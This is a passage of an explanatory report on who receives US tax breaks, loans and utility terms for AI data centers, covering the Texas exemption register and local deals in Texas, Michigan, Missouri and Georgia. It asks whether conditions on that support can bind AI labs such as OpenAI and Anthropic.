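# Who receives public support for AI data centers, and whether conditions on it can reach AI labs

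## Who builds, powers and rents AI data centers

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. In the United States, public support for these sites includes state and county tax waivers, federal loans to power companies, and sometimes good terms on electricity from regulated utilities. Much of the computing power serves frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models. But labs have mostly rented their computing, so the company named on a tax agreement or loan is often one that few people outside the industry know. This has begun to change, as some labs lease whole buildings or plan their own sites.

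To work out who gets the support, one first has to know who owns what.

### The companies behind a rented cluster

A cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together as one machine. When a lab rents one, up to five other kinds of company may be involved in providing it.

| Company | What it owns | What it sells | Contract with the next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site, sometimes with a grid connection | Land | Sale or ground lease, with the developer |
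| Developer (landlord) | The building, its cooling and electrical equipment | Space with power | Lease, with a cloud operator or a lab |
| Utility or power plant | Power lines, generators | Electricity | Service agreement or power purchase agreement, often with the developer |
| Chip owner | Chips and servers | Use of the chips | Equipment lease, with a cloud operator or a lab |
| Cloud operator | Often the chips, sometimes the building | Computing time | Cloud services agreement, with the lab |
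| Lab | Its models | Access to the models | Subscriptions and usage contracts, with the public |

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output on agreed terms. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and the data center directory Baxtel, Crusoe built eight buildings on the land company Lancium's campus in Abilene, Texas, and leases them to Oracle, which owns the chips and runs them for OpenAI.

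One company can fill several of the roles in the table, and the money for the chips often comes from different lenders than the money for the building. Epoch AI, a research group, traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Roughly $35 billion of it pays for computing systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for lease to Anthropic. Separate financing covers five data centers from Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has conditionally agreed to support much of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying.

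The table omits backers like Broadcom, though lenders care about them a great deal. Google plays a similar role on the building side, where it provided about $1.3 billion of credit support for Fluidstack's 25-year lease at a site in Abernathy, Texas, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*.

The contracts also vary widely in length. Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom for five years, but some of its power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years. These figures come from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed for its initial public offering. A 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips and may outlast the tenant's need for the building.

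### Four ways a lab can get computing power

The simplest way for a lab to get computing power is to buy cloud service from a hyperscaler, a very large general cloud company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. The hyperscaler usually owns the chips, and either owns the building or rents it from a developer. The hyperscaler or the developer, whichever runs the site, holds the power contract. The lab has a service contract but no property. Anthropic has committed to pay Google a minimum of about $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). These are take-or-pay contracts, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the clouds deliver.

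A cloud customer can have a building to itself. Amazon opened an $11 billion campus for Anthropic in 2025 and filled it with Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic may be the reason the campus exists, but Amazon buys the equipment.

A lab can also rent through a neocloud, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, which reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that it had 43 data centers and that its customers included nine of the ten leading model providers. A neocloud typically buys the chips with borrowed money and may own the building or rent it from a developer. If it rents, the developer often keeps the power contract, and there is one more company between the lab and whoever deals with the county. A current example of a neocloud rental is Anthropic's reported $45 billion deal for 460 megawatts at Nscale's campus in West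 Virginia, which has its own power plant (The Energy Mag, *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*).

The roles of some of these firms are hard to determine. The computing researcher Lockwood described an arrangement in which a third party builds the data center, Fluidstack apparently runs the chips, and Anthropic doesn't have to own land or sign power agreements. But according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Fluidstack provides development and operations services in a program where Anthropic itself leases the chips. Fluidstack's involvement at a site therefore doesn't establish who has the chips there.

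A lab that leases a building directly doesn't need a cloud company as an intermediary. The landlord owns the building, and the lab brings chips that it has bought or leased from someone else. For example, according to Macquarie (2026), Anthropic announced a venture in August 2026 called Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC will own the venture.

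Under a direct lease, either the landlord or the tenant can sign the power contract. In Kentucky, a subsidiary of the developer TeraWulf signed it, although Anthropic is the tenant and will fund the servers. Even when the landlord signs, the lab may carry part of the risk. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic has guaranteed one landlord's power purchase contract for up to $500 million.

Anthropic calls its version of direct leasing Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside partners will secure the real estate, power and facilities, and Anthropic will pay rent. For a tax assessor, that makes Anthropic a tenant, however long the lease. The figures in the prospectus also point to renting. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4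 billion of leases that had not yet started. The press has nonetheless described Anthropic Direct as Anthropic setting up its own data centers, and Forlini uses nearly those words.

Finally, a lab can own the site, including the building, the chips and the power contract. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is the closest current example. It trains Grok at its Colossus II data center and sells spare capacity there to Anthropic, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Its agreements with Anthropic come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Any obligation that a government managed to attach to such a contract could end with it.

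OpenAI may end up owning a data center in Effingham County, Georgia. It announced in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) that it is designing and developing a site there and contracting with the utility, Georgia Power, for 3.2 gigawatts. So the power contract, at least, will be in the lab's own name. OpenAI was still working out the financing and operating model at the time, and it is unclear who will own the buildings and chips.

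### What governments give, and to whom

A sales-tax exemption lets the buyer of equipment avoid paying sales tax on it. Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center (about $47 billion of a projected $71 billion at Nscale's West Virginia campus), so it matters who buys them. The Texas exemption covers the state's 6.25% tax but not local sales taxes, according to the Texas Comptroller, so a company that buys $1 billion of qualifying servers saves $62.5 million. Owners, operators and occupants of a Texas data center can each register for the exemption. A lab that buys its own servers could be an occupant, but one that buys cloud service instead has no server purchases to exempt.

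A property-tax abatement is an agreed cut in property tax for a set number of years. A payment in lieu of taxes is a negotiated sum that replaces some or all of the normal bill. Both benefit the owner of the taxed property, which for land and buildings is usually the developer. Many places also tax equipment, and there the chip owner gets a separate bill, which an abatement may or may not cover. The accounting firm BDO warns in *3 Key State and Local Tax Considerations Throughout a Data Center Lifecycle* that landlords and tenants both risk breaking reporting rules when it is unclear which of them owns the equipment.

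A company normally deducts the cost of chips or buildings from its taxable income gradually over the asset's life. Accelerated depreciation lets it deduct more of the cost in the early years. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and pays income tax at 21%. The deductions save it $210 million in tax, whether the savings come at $42 million a year for five years or all in the first year. At an interest rate of 10%, getting them all in the first year is worth roughly $35 million more. The relief goes to whoever owns the asset for tax purposes, though an owner without taxable profit gains little from it right away. Tax Foundation (2025), a research group that favors broad and neutral taxes, lists the treatment of capital costs among the factors that influence where companies put data centers.

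The Tax Foundation would object to calling all of this "support". It argues that states should not charge sales tax on business machinery in any industry, so an exemption for servers merely gives data centers what every business should have. That is a serious point about whether an exemption is a subsidy, but it doesn't change who gets the money. Here, "support" means relief from a tax or cost that would otherwise apply.

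Government loans and loan guarantees both support the borrower. In a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, which makes the loan safer and lowers its interest rate. This can save a lot of money for data center companies, which borrow heavily. Lockwood estimated that CoreWeave was paying between 9% and 15% on loans secured by its chips in early 2025. A guarantee that took five percentage points off the rate on a $1 billion loan would save $50 million a year. However, the federal energy loans that matter most for data centers go to utilities and power plant owners, which are at least two contracts away from a lab that buys cloud service.

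Favorable electricity terms, such as a discounted rate or a grid upgrade that other customers help pay for, go to the customer named in the power contract. Any such terms would therefore go to a TeraWulf subsidiary in Kentucky, where it signed the contract, and to OpenAI in Georgia, where it is contracting for itself. Some utilities guard against such favorable treatment with a large-load tariff, a set of terms for very big users that often includes minimum payments and collateral.

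### Where the money goes and where the duties go

The recipient of public support is the party that a law or agreement gives it to. A beneficiary is any party that ends up better off because of it. A developer that gets a tax abatement is a recipient, and its tenant is a beneficiary if the abatement lowers the rent, which is not guaranteed. BDO observes that landlords often overlook sales-tax exemptions, which leaves them no saving to pass on.

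Each piece of support raises two questions. How much of its value reaches the lab through lower prices or charges (the benefit pass-through), and does the lab have to do anything in return? Governments attach promises to support, about jobs for example, but a promise normally binds only the party that made it. A government can also bind tenants, customers or suppliers by imposing a flow-down condition, which is an obligation that the recipient must include in its contracts with them.

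The company that benefits from public support may not be the one that has to meet its conditions. In a hypothetical example, a landlord called Corliss owns a data center and rents it to an AI lab called Tern. The county normally charges $12 million a year in property tax on the building, but agrees to charge $2 million a year for ten years. In exchange, Corliss promises to employ 60 people and publish the site's water use.

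Suppose Corliss and Tern have a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays property tax, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. Tern's tax bill falls by $10 million a year, so the whole value of the abatement passes through. The promises stay with Corliss. If Corliss hires only 20 people, the county can use a clawback, a term that lets it recover the support, but it has to recover from Corliss, because Tern never signed anything with the county. (Tern might still end up paying, if the lease makes it responsible for any property tax that comes due later.)

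Under a different lease, Corliss pays the property tax itself and charges a fixed rent that the two companies agreed on before anyone considered an abatement. Corliss keeps the entire $10 million, so the pass-through is zero. But this time, as a condition of the abatement, the county requires every lease at the site to make the occupant publish its own electricity use. Tern must therefore report its use publicly every year, even though the tax cut saves it nothing.

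Most real cases probably fall between these two. If Tern had taken the abatement into account when negotiating the rent, it might have got $4 million of the $10 million, a pass-through of 40%. If Tern bought cloud service from a neocloud that rented the building, the county's reporting rule would bind only the neocloud, unless the county had also required the neocloud to include the rule in its contract with Tern.

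## What tax laws and public registers show about who gets the tax relief

Texas publishes the names of the companies that may buy data center equipment without paying state sales tax, and Anthropic appears on the list three times. Most states with a similar exemption don't publish the names, so the Texas list is the best public evidence of whether this relief goes to landlords, cloud companies or labs.

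### How the Texas exemption works

Texas created its data center exemption in 2013. Two years later, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the temporary exemption of certain tangible personal property* added a category for large projects. That category now covers most of the big AI sites.

Under the large-project law, available on FindLaw, three kinds of company can claim the exemption: a qualifying owner, which owns a building at the site; a qualifying operator, which controls access to the site; and a qualifying occupant, which contracts with the owner or operator to place equipment there and use it. One company can hold all three roles, as SpaceX does at its Starbase computing facility.

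All three can make tax-free purchases of servers, storage, networking gear, software, cooling and electrical systems, backup generators and electricity if the site needs them to operate. Office equipment and janitorial supplies remain taxable.

To qualify, a project needs at least 250,000 square feet of space, and the companies involved must meet three thresholds:

- They invest at least $500 million over five years.
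- They create at least 40 jobs in the county, each paying at least 120% of the county's average weekly wage and lasting at least five years.
- They agree to contract for at least 20 megawatts of transmission capacity.

The companies can meet these thresholds jointly, so a lab can rely on its landlord's spending. A lab that leases its chips may have to, because equipment held under an operating lease doesn't count as capital investment, according to *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* from the Texas Comptroller, the state's tax collector. A contractor's staff can count toward the 40 jobs if the contract assigns their positions permanently to the site. These requirements are easy to meet for a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars.

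The exemption lasts 20 years from the date the Comptroller certifies the project, which covers several generations of chips. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that some computing equipment lasts as little as three years under the strain of AI work. Replacement equipment doesn't count toward the $500 million, but companies can still buy it tax-free.

If a project misses its thresholds, the Comptroller revokes every registration connected with it. Each company then owes the tax on its own exempt purchases, with penalties and interest from the date of purchase. A lab that registers as an occupant could therefore owe the state a great deal of money because its landlord hired too few people. The public gets little from the lab in return for the tax relief, but the lab is directly liable to the state, even without a flow-down condition in its lease.

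A project can have only one occupant, and the Texas Comptroller doesn't allow that occupant to sublease any of the space or equipment. Oracle is the occupant at Abilene, so OpenAI can't appear on the register as a second occupant of the same buildings. It can only buy computing from Oracle, and the Comptroller presumably regards that as a service rather than a sublease.

### Who saves the money on $10 billion of servers

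Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers for a large project in Texas. The state tax would normally be 6.25%, or $625 million, and the exemption reduces it to zero. The saving goes first to the buyer. If Oracle buys the servers and sells computing time to a lab, the lab gains only if Oracle charges it less as a result. If the lab is the registered occupant and buys the servers itself, it gets the saving directly.

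The Texas law excludes equipment leased for a year or less, which implies that longer leases qualify. Texas normally taxes the payments on such a lease, so a lab with a five-year chip lease would save tax on each payment instead of all at the start.

It is unclear whether large projects are also exempt from local sales tax, because the Comptroller's guidance on them is inconsistent. Under one passage, the exemption covers only the state tax, and retailers must collect the local tax. Another passage describes qualifying purchases as exempt from sales and use tax, and mentions local tax only on purchases that don't qualify. Local rates in Texas go up to 2%, so the local tax on this purchase could be as much as $200 million.

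The tax saving on electricity is smaller but recurs every year. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a site drawing one gigawatt around the clock would spend about $438 million a year on power and avoid about $27 million in state tax. The registered company that buys the power gets this saving, and that company may be the landlord even where the lab buys the servers.

### Counting the names on the Texas register

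The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* lists every registered site with its owner, occupant and operator. The page is undated, but its newest entries took effect on November 19, 2026. It lists 126 large projects, about half with effective dates in 2026, and about 70 smaller data centers.

The table below sorts the large projects by the company registered as occupant, even if another company uses the computing. Obvious affiliates count under their parent company. For example, Design LLC counts as Google because the two appear together at many sites, and the IE US Hardware companies count as IREN, a bitcoin miner that became a neocloud.

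| Type of occupant | Large projects | Names on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 51 | Oracle 21, Google 15, Microsoft 8, Amazon 7 |
| Developer or bitcoin miner | 44 | Riot 6, and many others with one to three each |
| Neocloud | 11 | CoreWeave 5, IREN 4, Lambda 1, Nscale 1 |
| Company of unclear ownership | 11 | Paile 5, Polmer 3, Crux Cinco Tenant 1, Roadrunner Leap 1, Winner 1 |
| AI lab | 8 | Anthropic 3, Orion DC I 2, Poolside 2, SpaceX 1 |
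| Other | 1 | Tesla |

Hyperscalers occupy about 40% of the projects, and AI labs about 6%. The labs' share depends on which companies count as labs. Counting Google as a lab, since it trains the Gemini models, would add 15 projects to the labs' total, bringing it to 23. A strict definition of a frontier lab would exclude Poolside, a much smaller company that builds coding models.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of size. The Abilene campus has ten, one for each building or phase, while a single entry covers the whole Nexus site at Hubbard, which has 14 registered owners. Oracle is the occupant in the first eight Abilene entries and in ten more for sites that the developer Vantage has registered as TX 301 to TX 310.

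Anthropic is the occupant at three projects: Hubbard, Fluidstack Abernathy, and Cipher Barber Lake, where the landlord is a bitcoin mining company and Fluidstack is the operator. All three entries use the lab's legal name, Anthropic, PBC, so Anthropic can claim the exemption itself at these sites rather than rely on a supplier to pass on the saving. CoreWeave, Poolside and SpaceX also appear under recognizable names, though some entries are for subsidiaries.

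The labs' share will probably grow, because developers often seem to register a project before they have a tenant. The registration numbers are some evidence of this, since they show that Anthropic was the second occupant registered at Barber Lake and Oracle the third at the first Abilene project. The two newest Abilene projects, IX and X, still have the landlord's own companies as occupants. Some of the 44 projects now listed under developers and miners may therefore later have a lab or a cloud company as a registered occupant.

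A project's effective date doesn't show when a lab arrived, because under the Comptroller's refund rules for qualifying data centers, a new occupant's registration is retroactive to the date the site was certified. A company that joins late can then seek refunds of tax it has already paid on equipment for the site.

### Who is behind Orion DC I

OpenAI's name does not appear on the register. But one of the Texas sites planned for the company is in Milam County, where Orion DC I, LLC is the occupant of both registered projects.

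There is good evidence that this company belongs to OpenAI. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* identifies Orion DC I as an OpenAI affiliate that signed 15-year triple-net leases on both buildings in January 2026, guaranteed by OpenAI Global, LLC. The landlord is SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group. SB Energy describes OpenAI as its customer at Milam County, through an affiliate, in prospectus text published by Renaissance Capital. A state building filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), lists an OpenAI contact as the tenant of the first building. OpenAI (2026) also announced that it had chosen SB Energy to build and operate the 1.2-gigawatt site. Only Baxtel links OpenAI to the name Orion DC I, but the other documents fit that link well.

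OpenAI therefore appears to hold two Texas registrations through an affiliate. Whether it will get the tax saving on the servers is less clear. According to Baxtel, OpenAI supplies its own servers and chips, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* describes the chips as owned by SoftBank and used by OpenAI. If OpenAI buys them, its affiliate can claim the whole exemption at purchase. If SoftBank owns them and leases them to the affiliate for more than a year, the affiliate should avoid sales tax on the lease payments, but SoftBank will set those payments.

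Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $32.5 billion. If two-thirds of that goes to chips and servers, roughly the share at Nscale's West Virginia campus, the state tax on them would be about $1.3 billion.

### Tenants in other states

Other states also let tenants qualify, as Texas does. Virginia's tax code, as it stood before the state's 2026 budget dispute, lets a data center operator sign an agreement with the state on behalf of itself and its tenants, and counts their new jobs together. Arizona's statute extends the exemption to a "qualified colocation tenant", meaning a customer that takes a minimum amount of power under a multi-year contract. Florida's law, as amended in 2025, requires a site to have at least 100 megawatts of computing load, including at least one megawatt for each owner or tenant.

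| State | Can a tenant qualify? | Can several tenants share a site? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes, as the registered occupant | Only as separate projects, each with one occupant |
| Virginia | Yes, through the operator's agreement with the state | Yes |
| Arizona | Yes, above a minimum size | Yes |
| Florida | Yes, above a minimum size | Yes |

A lab that rents one hall of a large building could therefore qualify more easily in Arizona than in Texas. Texas allows several qualifying data centers in one building, but each must have at least 100,000 square feet and meet the investment and job requirements separately.

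Ohio grants the relief through agreements it negotiates with individual companies. A company first talks privately with JobsOhio, the state's economic development agency, and a five-member board then votes on the deal. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* counted 19 active agreements, worth about $549 million when signed. In return, the companies promised to invest $13 billion and create 496 jobs. Amazon, Meta and Google have agreements, as do developers such as Vantage and CyrusOne. In December 2025 the board approved a ten-year, 50% exemption for Crusoe, the landlord at Abilene, for a planned site in Springfield.

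Negotiating an agreement lets the state ask for something specific, which it can't do when a company qualifies by meeting the thresholds in a statute. But the state can ask this only of the company it negotiates with, which at Springfield is Crusoe, not whoever later rents the building.

These rules are changing quickly. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks, according to CBPP, a budget research group, but only eight states passed one. Maine was the only state to repeal all its tax subsidies for data centers. In Texas, the chair of the state Senate's finance committee has talked about filing a repeal bill for the session that begins in January 2027.

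### Federal depreciation goes to the owner of the chips

The federal tax law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets a business deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year it starts using the equipment. An earlier law had been phasing out this deduction, called 100% bonus depreciation, but the 2025 act made it permanent for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025. Chips and servers qualify, and some of a data center's electrical and cooling equipment may too. The shell of the building generally doesn't, because businesses must deduct the cost of a commercial building over 39 years.

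On the ordinary schedule for computers, the owner deducts 20% of the cost in the first year, 32% in the second and the rest over the following four. For $10 billion of chips and a 21% tax rate, the deductions save the owner $2.1 billion in total, whether they are spread over those six years or all taken in the first. At an interest rate of 10%, taking them all in the first year is worth about $310 million more, which is about half the Texas sales-tax saving on the same chips.

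Only the tax owner of the equipment can take these deductions. Tax authorities and courts decide who that is by looking at who has the benefits and risks of ownership, whatever the contract is called. If a chip company leases servers to a lab for five years and then takes them back, it bears the risk that they will be worth little by then, so it is normally the tax owner, and the lab deducts its rent instead. If the lab can buy the servers at the end for a token price, the lease counts as a purchase on credit, and the lab is the tax owner.

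The state and federal relief on the same servers can therefore go to different companies. Under a genuine five-year lease in Texas, the lab, as registered occupant, avoids sales tax on its lease payments, while the leasing company takes the federal depreciation deduction. This may suit both companies if the lab has no taxable profit yet, because a profitable leasing company can use the deduction right away and may charge lower rent as a result.

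No public register shows who claims depreciation. Companies claim it on their tax returns, which are confidential, so outsiders have to work out the likely claimant from leases and financial filings.

### What the registers leave out

A registration allows a company to buy equipment tax-free but doesn't show that the company has bought any, and the Texas register has no dollar figures. The Texas Tribune asked the Comptroller for the value of the tax break at each facility while reporting *Texas Is Giving Data Centers More Than $1 Billion in Tax Breaks* (2026). The Comptroller refused, citing a state law that protects competitive business information. Nobody outside the state government and the companies can say how much Anthropic has saved at its three sites, or whether it has saved anything yet.

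Texas expected to forgo at least $1.3 billion statewide this fiscal year, which gives only a sense of the scale of the relief. The Tribune considered that figure likely to be far too low. The rough calculation for Milam County also suggests this, since the state could forgo about as much tax on equipment for that one site, although the purchases may be spread over several years.

Company names can also conceal who is involved. Meta has a large data center in Fort Worth, but its name isn't on the Texas register. In Ohio, Meta got its exemption through Sidecat LLC, Amazon through Vadata, and Google through Montauk Innovations. The 11 Texas projects in the "unclear ownership" row may well belong to entities like these. At one of them, Cinco, the tenant is an unfamiliar company, but the operators are Google and its affiliate Design LLC. If all 11 belonged to hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' share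 of the large projects would rise from 40% to 49%.

Building filings sometimes show who will use a data center's computers, as they help to do in Milam County. But the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing for a $292 million building owned by GN DC1 LLC in Armstrong County lists the tenant as "Not Assigned". GN DC1 is also the project's registered occupant, so neither the filing nor the registration shows who will use the computers. There may not have been a tenant when the company filed.

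Even so, Texas discloses more than most states. Route Fifty's *Most states don't disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025) covers research by Good Jobs First, a watchdog group, which found that only 11 of at least 36 states with subsidies specifically for data centers disclose which companies receive them. The 11 include Texas, Arizona and Ohio but not Virginia, the world's largest data center market, so the same count is impossible there. Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax.

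Good Jobs First has called for ending these tax breaks, but others can check its disclosure findings against what states publish. In *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, the group's report on state budgets, LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) called transparency uneven despite Statement 77, an accounting rule that requires state and local governments to report the revenue they lose to tax abatements. A year later the group found that 14 states still didn't disclose how much their data center tax breaks cost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Illinois isn't one of the 14, but Hong notes that the state's annual report on the program stopped giving a yearly loss figure in fiscal 2023.

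Published estimates can also be badly wrong. Bloomberg Tax estimated the cost of Georgia's exemption at $625 million for the year. Georgia later raised its projection for fiscal 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to a Good Jobs First update quoted by AutoInformed.

Good Jobs First wants every state and locality to comply fully with Statement 77, with figures going back to fiscal 2017, WRHI (2026) reports. It also wants annual reports on how much each local government loses because of state-level abatements, and cites Nevada's as a model. Such reports would help taxpayers see what the exemptions cost, but not how much a particular lab saved, because Statement 77 lets governments report a total for each program without naming the companies. They also wouldn't show whether Oracle's prices to OpenAI reflect the tax it avoided at Abilene, since those prices are in a private contract.

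## Local tax deals traced project by project

Property tax in the United States is mostly local, and a county or city that waives part of it for a data center usually negotiates the terms with the company. As with Ohio's state agreements, negotiating lets officials ask for things like quieter cooling fans or money for the schools. They could also set conditions on the AI work itself, such as outside testing of the models trained at the site.

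The table below compares five deals for AI data centers. Developers made the first three, and AI companies or their affiliates made the last two.

| Place | Company that made the deal | Property-tax relief | Intended user of the computers | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Lancium and Crusoe | Up to 85% | OpenAI, through Oracle | $2.4 billion of investment, 357 jobs |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related | 50% for 12 years, on $4.8 billion of value | OpenAI, through Oracle | Terms of a court order |
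| Callaway County, Missouri | Crusoe | Payments in place of personal property tax | Not publicly named | Payments toward local services |
| Effingham County, Georgia | Octans GA, an OpenAI affiliate | 50% for 15 years, at 2026 tax rates | OpenAI | $20 billion of investment, 400 jobs |
| Atlanta, Georgia | X and xAI | About $10.1 million over 10 years | X and xAI | Community programs costing about $300,000 a year |

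If a promise fails, the local government has to pursue the company in the second column, whoever uses the computers.

### Abilene, Texas

The first Abilene tax deal was made before ChatGPT was released. The city and Taylor County approved abatements for Lancium in December 2021, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*. The Texas Economic Development Council says they were the first abatements either government had agreed to in over a decade. Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021) reported that Lancium was planning a campus for bitcoin mining and data centers, where it and its customers would invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 jobs. Crusoe later joined to construct the buildings. The agreements with the two companies cut property taxes by up to 85% in return for at least $2.4 billion of investment and 357 jobs.

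Negotiators in 2021 could not have written a term about OpenAI's conduct. Even in November 2024, when construction was under way, the public announcement carried by the Texas Economic Development Council (2024) identified Crusoe's future tenant, Oracle, only as a "Fortune 100 tenant". OpenAI's part in the project became public two months later, when President Trump announced Stargate, OpenAI's data center program.

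The intended user of the next phase also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), Crusoe had planned an expansion for OpenAI and Oracle, but Microsoft took it after Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest. The Republic reports that OpenAI had declined to pursue it. The two Microsoft buildings stand on land that Lancium bought in 2025, so the 2021 agreements may not cover them. A condition on any occupant of the expansion would have bound Microsoft, unlike one that named only OpenAI.

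Abilene's officials defend the deal mainly by pointing to revenue. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, estimated in *Project Radiance* (2025) that the eight buildings would bring the city $22.6 million and the county $18.0 million a year in property tax for 20 years. Those sums equal about a third of the city's current property tax revenue and a quarter of the county's. The agency also expected 400 jobs. In a statement the agency released in 2025, Mayor Weldon Hurt said the positions would let families "build their futures right here in West Texas".

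The city and county together would collect an estimated average of $40.6 million a year over 20 years, less than 0.1% of the announced $47 billion investment. Each job would correspond to about $118 million of investment. The abatement only partly explains this low percentage. Texas law limits abatements to ten years, so the 20-year average should include years of full taxation, but servers lose value quickly, which also reduces the tax on them. The agency's summary gives no figure for the tax that the two governments will forgo.

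Texas law requires a tax abatement agreement to let the government recover lost tax if the owner fails to make the promised improvements. In Abilene, the city and county would have to recover the lost tax from Lancium or Crusoe. The known conditions concern investment and jobs, so nothing OpenAI does with its models would put the abatement at risk.

### Saline Township, Michigan

Related, a real estate company, obtained its tax break in Saline Township partly by suing. It is developing a 250-acre site there, called The Barn, for Oracle and its customer OpenAI. In its lawsuit, it accused township officials of trying to prevent the project. The suit led to a court order that bound the township to approve a 50% property-tax cut for 12 years, according to Gardner (2026), *Massive data center wins local tax break*.

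The order left the size of the cut open to dispute. The project was worth $4.8 billion at the time of the deal, but $43 billion by July 2026, and the developer asked for tax relief worth $147 million a year. The township board voted to apply the 50% cut only to the original $4.8 billion. Gardner estimates that this relief is worth less than $20 million a year.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If half the tax on $43 billion is $147 million, the full tax is $294 million, or about 0.7% of the value. At that rate, half the tax on $4.8 billion is about $16 million. If the project is worth $43 billion and the township taxes the value above $4.8 billion normally, the bill will be about $278 million a year instead of the $147 million the developer wanted. Both versions had the same percentage and term, so a report that gave only those would omit a difference of $131 million a year.

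Residents spoke against the project for nearly two hours before the vote, as they had a week earlier. Township Supervisor Tom Hammond told them that denying the tax break to stop the development would violate the court order, and that the order also gave the township many protections. The township got those protections through the lawsuit, and it couldn't demand much more in exchange for the abatement because a court had already ordered it to grant one. It also had no separate deal with Oracle or OpenAI in which it could raise how the computers would be used.

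### Callaway County, Missouri

Callaway County's commissioners approved a tax agreement with Crusoe on December 1, 2026. Crusoe will pay toward public services such as healthcare, law enforcement and utilities instead of paying personal property tax, according to *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (Higgins, 2026).

The agreement uses Chapter 100 of Missouri's statutes. Under a typical Chapter 100 deal, the county issues bonds and takes legal title to the property, and the company leases it back. County-owned property is exempt from property tax, so the company makes negotiated payments instead. The bonds are mostly a legal device, since the company or its lender usually buys them and the county's taxpayers don't have to repay them.

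Google's deal in nearby Montgomery County shows how the payments can work, though Callaway's percentages may be quite different. Google will pay all of its real estate tax but only 30% of its personal property tax, according to KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026). Ambulance and fire districts will still get their full normal revenue. Commissioner Ryan Poston argued that this was better than the alternative, because the site is in an enterprise zone where Google could have had a full abatement on its real estate.

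Personal property in a data center is mostly chips and servers. If the tenant owns them, as Oracle does at Abilene, much of the tax relief could go to a company that made no promises to the county. But Crusoe also sells cloud services and may put its own chips in the building. Neither Crusoe nor the county appears to have named an end user, so residents can't tell which AI lab, if any, will benefit.

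The public debate has been about other things. Water use was the main topic at a forum on the plan that a residents' group held in the summer of 2026, Commissioner Christopher Scott told ABC 17 News. The plan was then for an 800,000-square-foot building. Water use may be less of a concern if Crusoe uses the closed-loop air cooling described in Baxtel's *Crusoe*, which recirculates its water. Crusoe would also pay for the utility upgrades. Residents were still questioning the commissioners at a meeting the night before the vote, according to KBIA's *'The wild, wild west'* (2026).

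Callaway County has no planning and zoning commission, so the tax agreement was one of the few places where the county could have set conditions on the project.

### Effingham County, Georgia

OpenAI negotiated directly with officials in Effingham County, Georgia. On July 21, 2026, the county's industrial development authority approved a memorandum of understanding with Octans GA LLC, a Delaware-based affiliate of OpenAI. The company committed to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five construction phases from 2028 to 2034, according to the news organization The Current, which obtained more than 150 pages of records.

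Octans will pay half the normal property tax on its buildings and equipment for 15 years. Officials expect those payments to total about $870 million, so the discount should be worth about the same amount at 2026 rates. Officials also say OpenAI will become the county's largest taxpayer. The payments would average $58 million a year, while Georgia Power, currently the largest taxpayer, paid $7 million in 2025.

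The deal fixes the tax rate at its 2026 level for all 15 years. This protects OpenAI if local rates rise, but OpenAI won't benefit if they fall. The county hopes to cut them. County Manager Tim Callanan said the revenue could let the county eliminate its property tax on primary homes as early as 2027, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*.

The development authority argued that the county and its schools would receive more tax revenue with the abatement than without it. OpenAI is paying half of the 2026 rate, so on tax payments alone this holds only if rates fall by more than half. But Georgia also gives extra money to school districts with a small tax base per student, and the deal keeps the data center off the county's official list of taxable property. The district can therefore collect payments from a $20 billion project and keep its state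 grant, which shifts some of the deal's cost to taxpayers elsewhere in Georgia.

OpenAI's public promises go well beyond the commitments reported from the memorandum:

- The memorandum requires 400 jobs in total. OpenAI says the site may eventually have more than 1,000.
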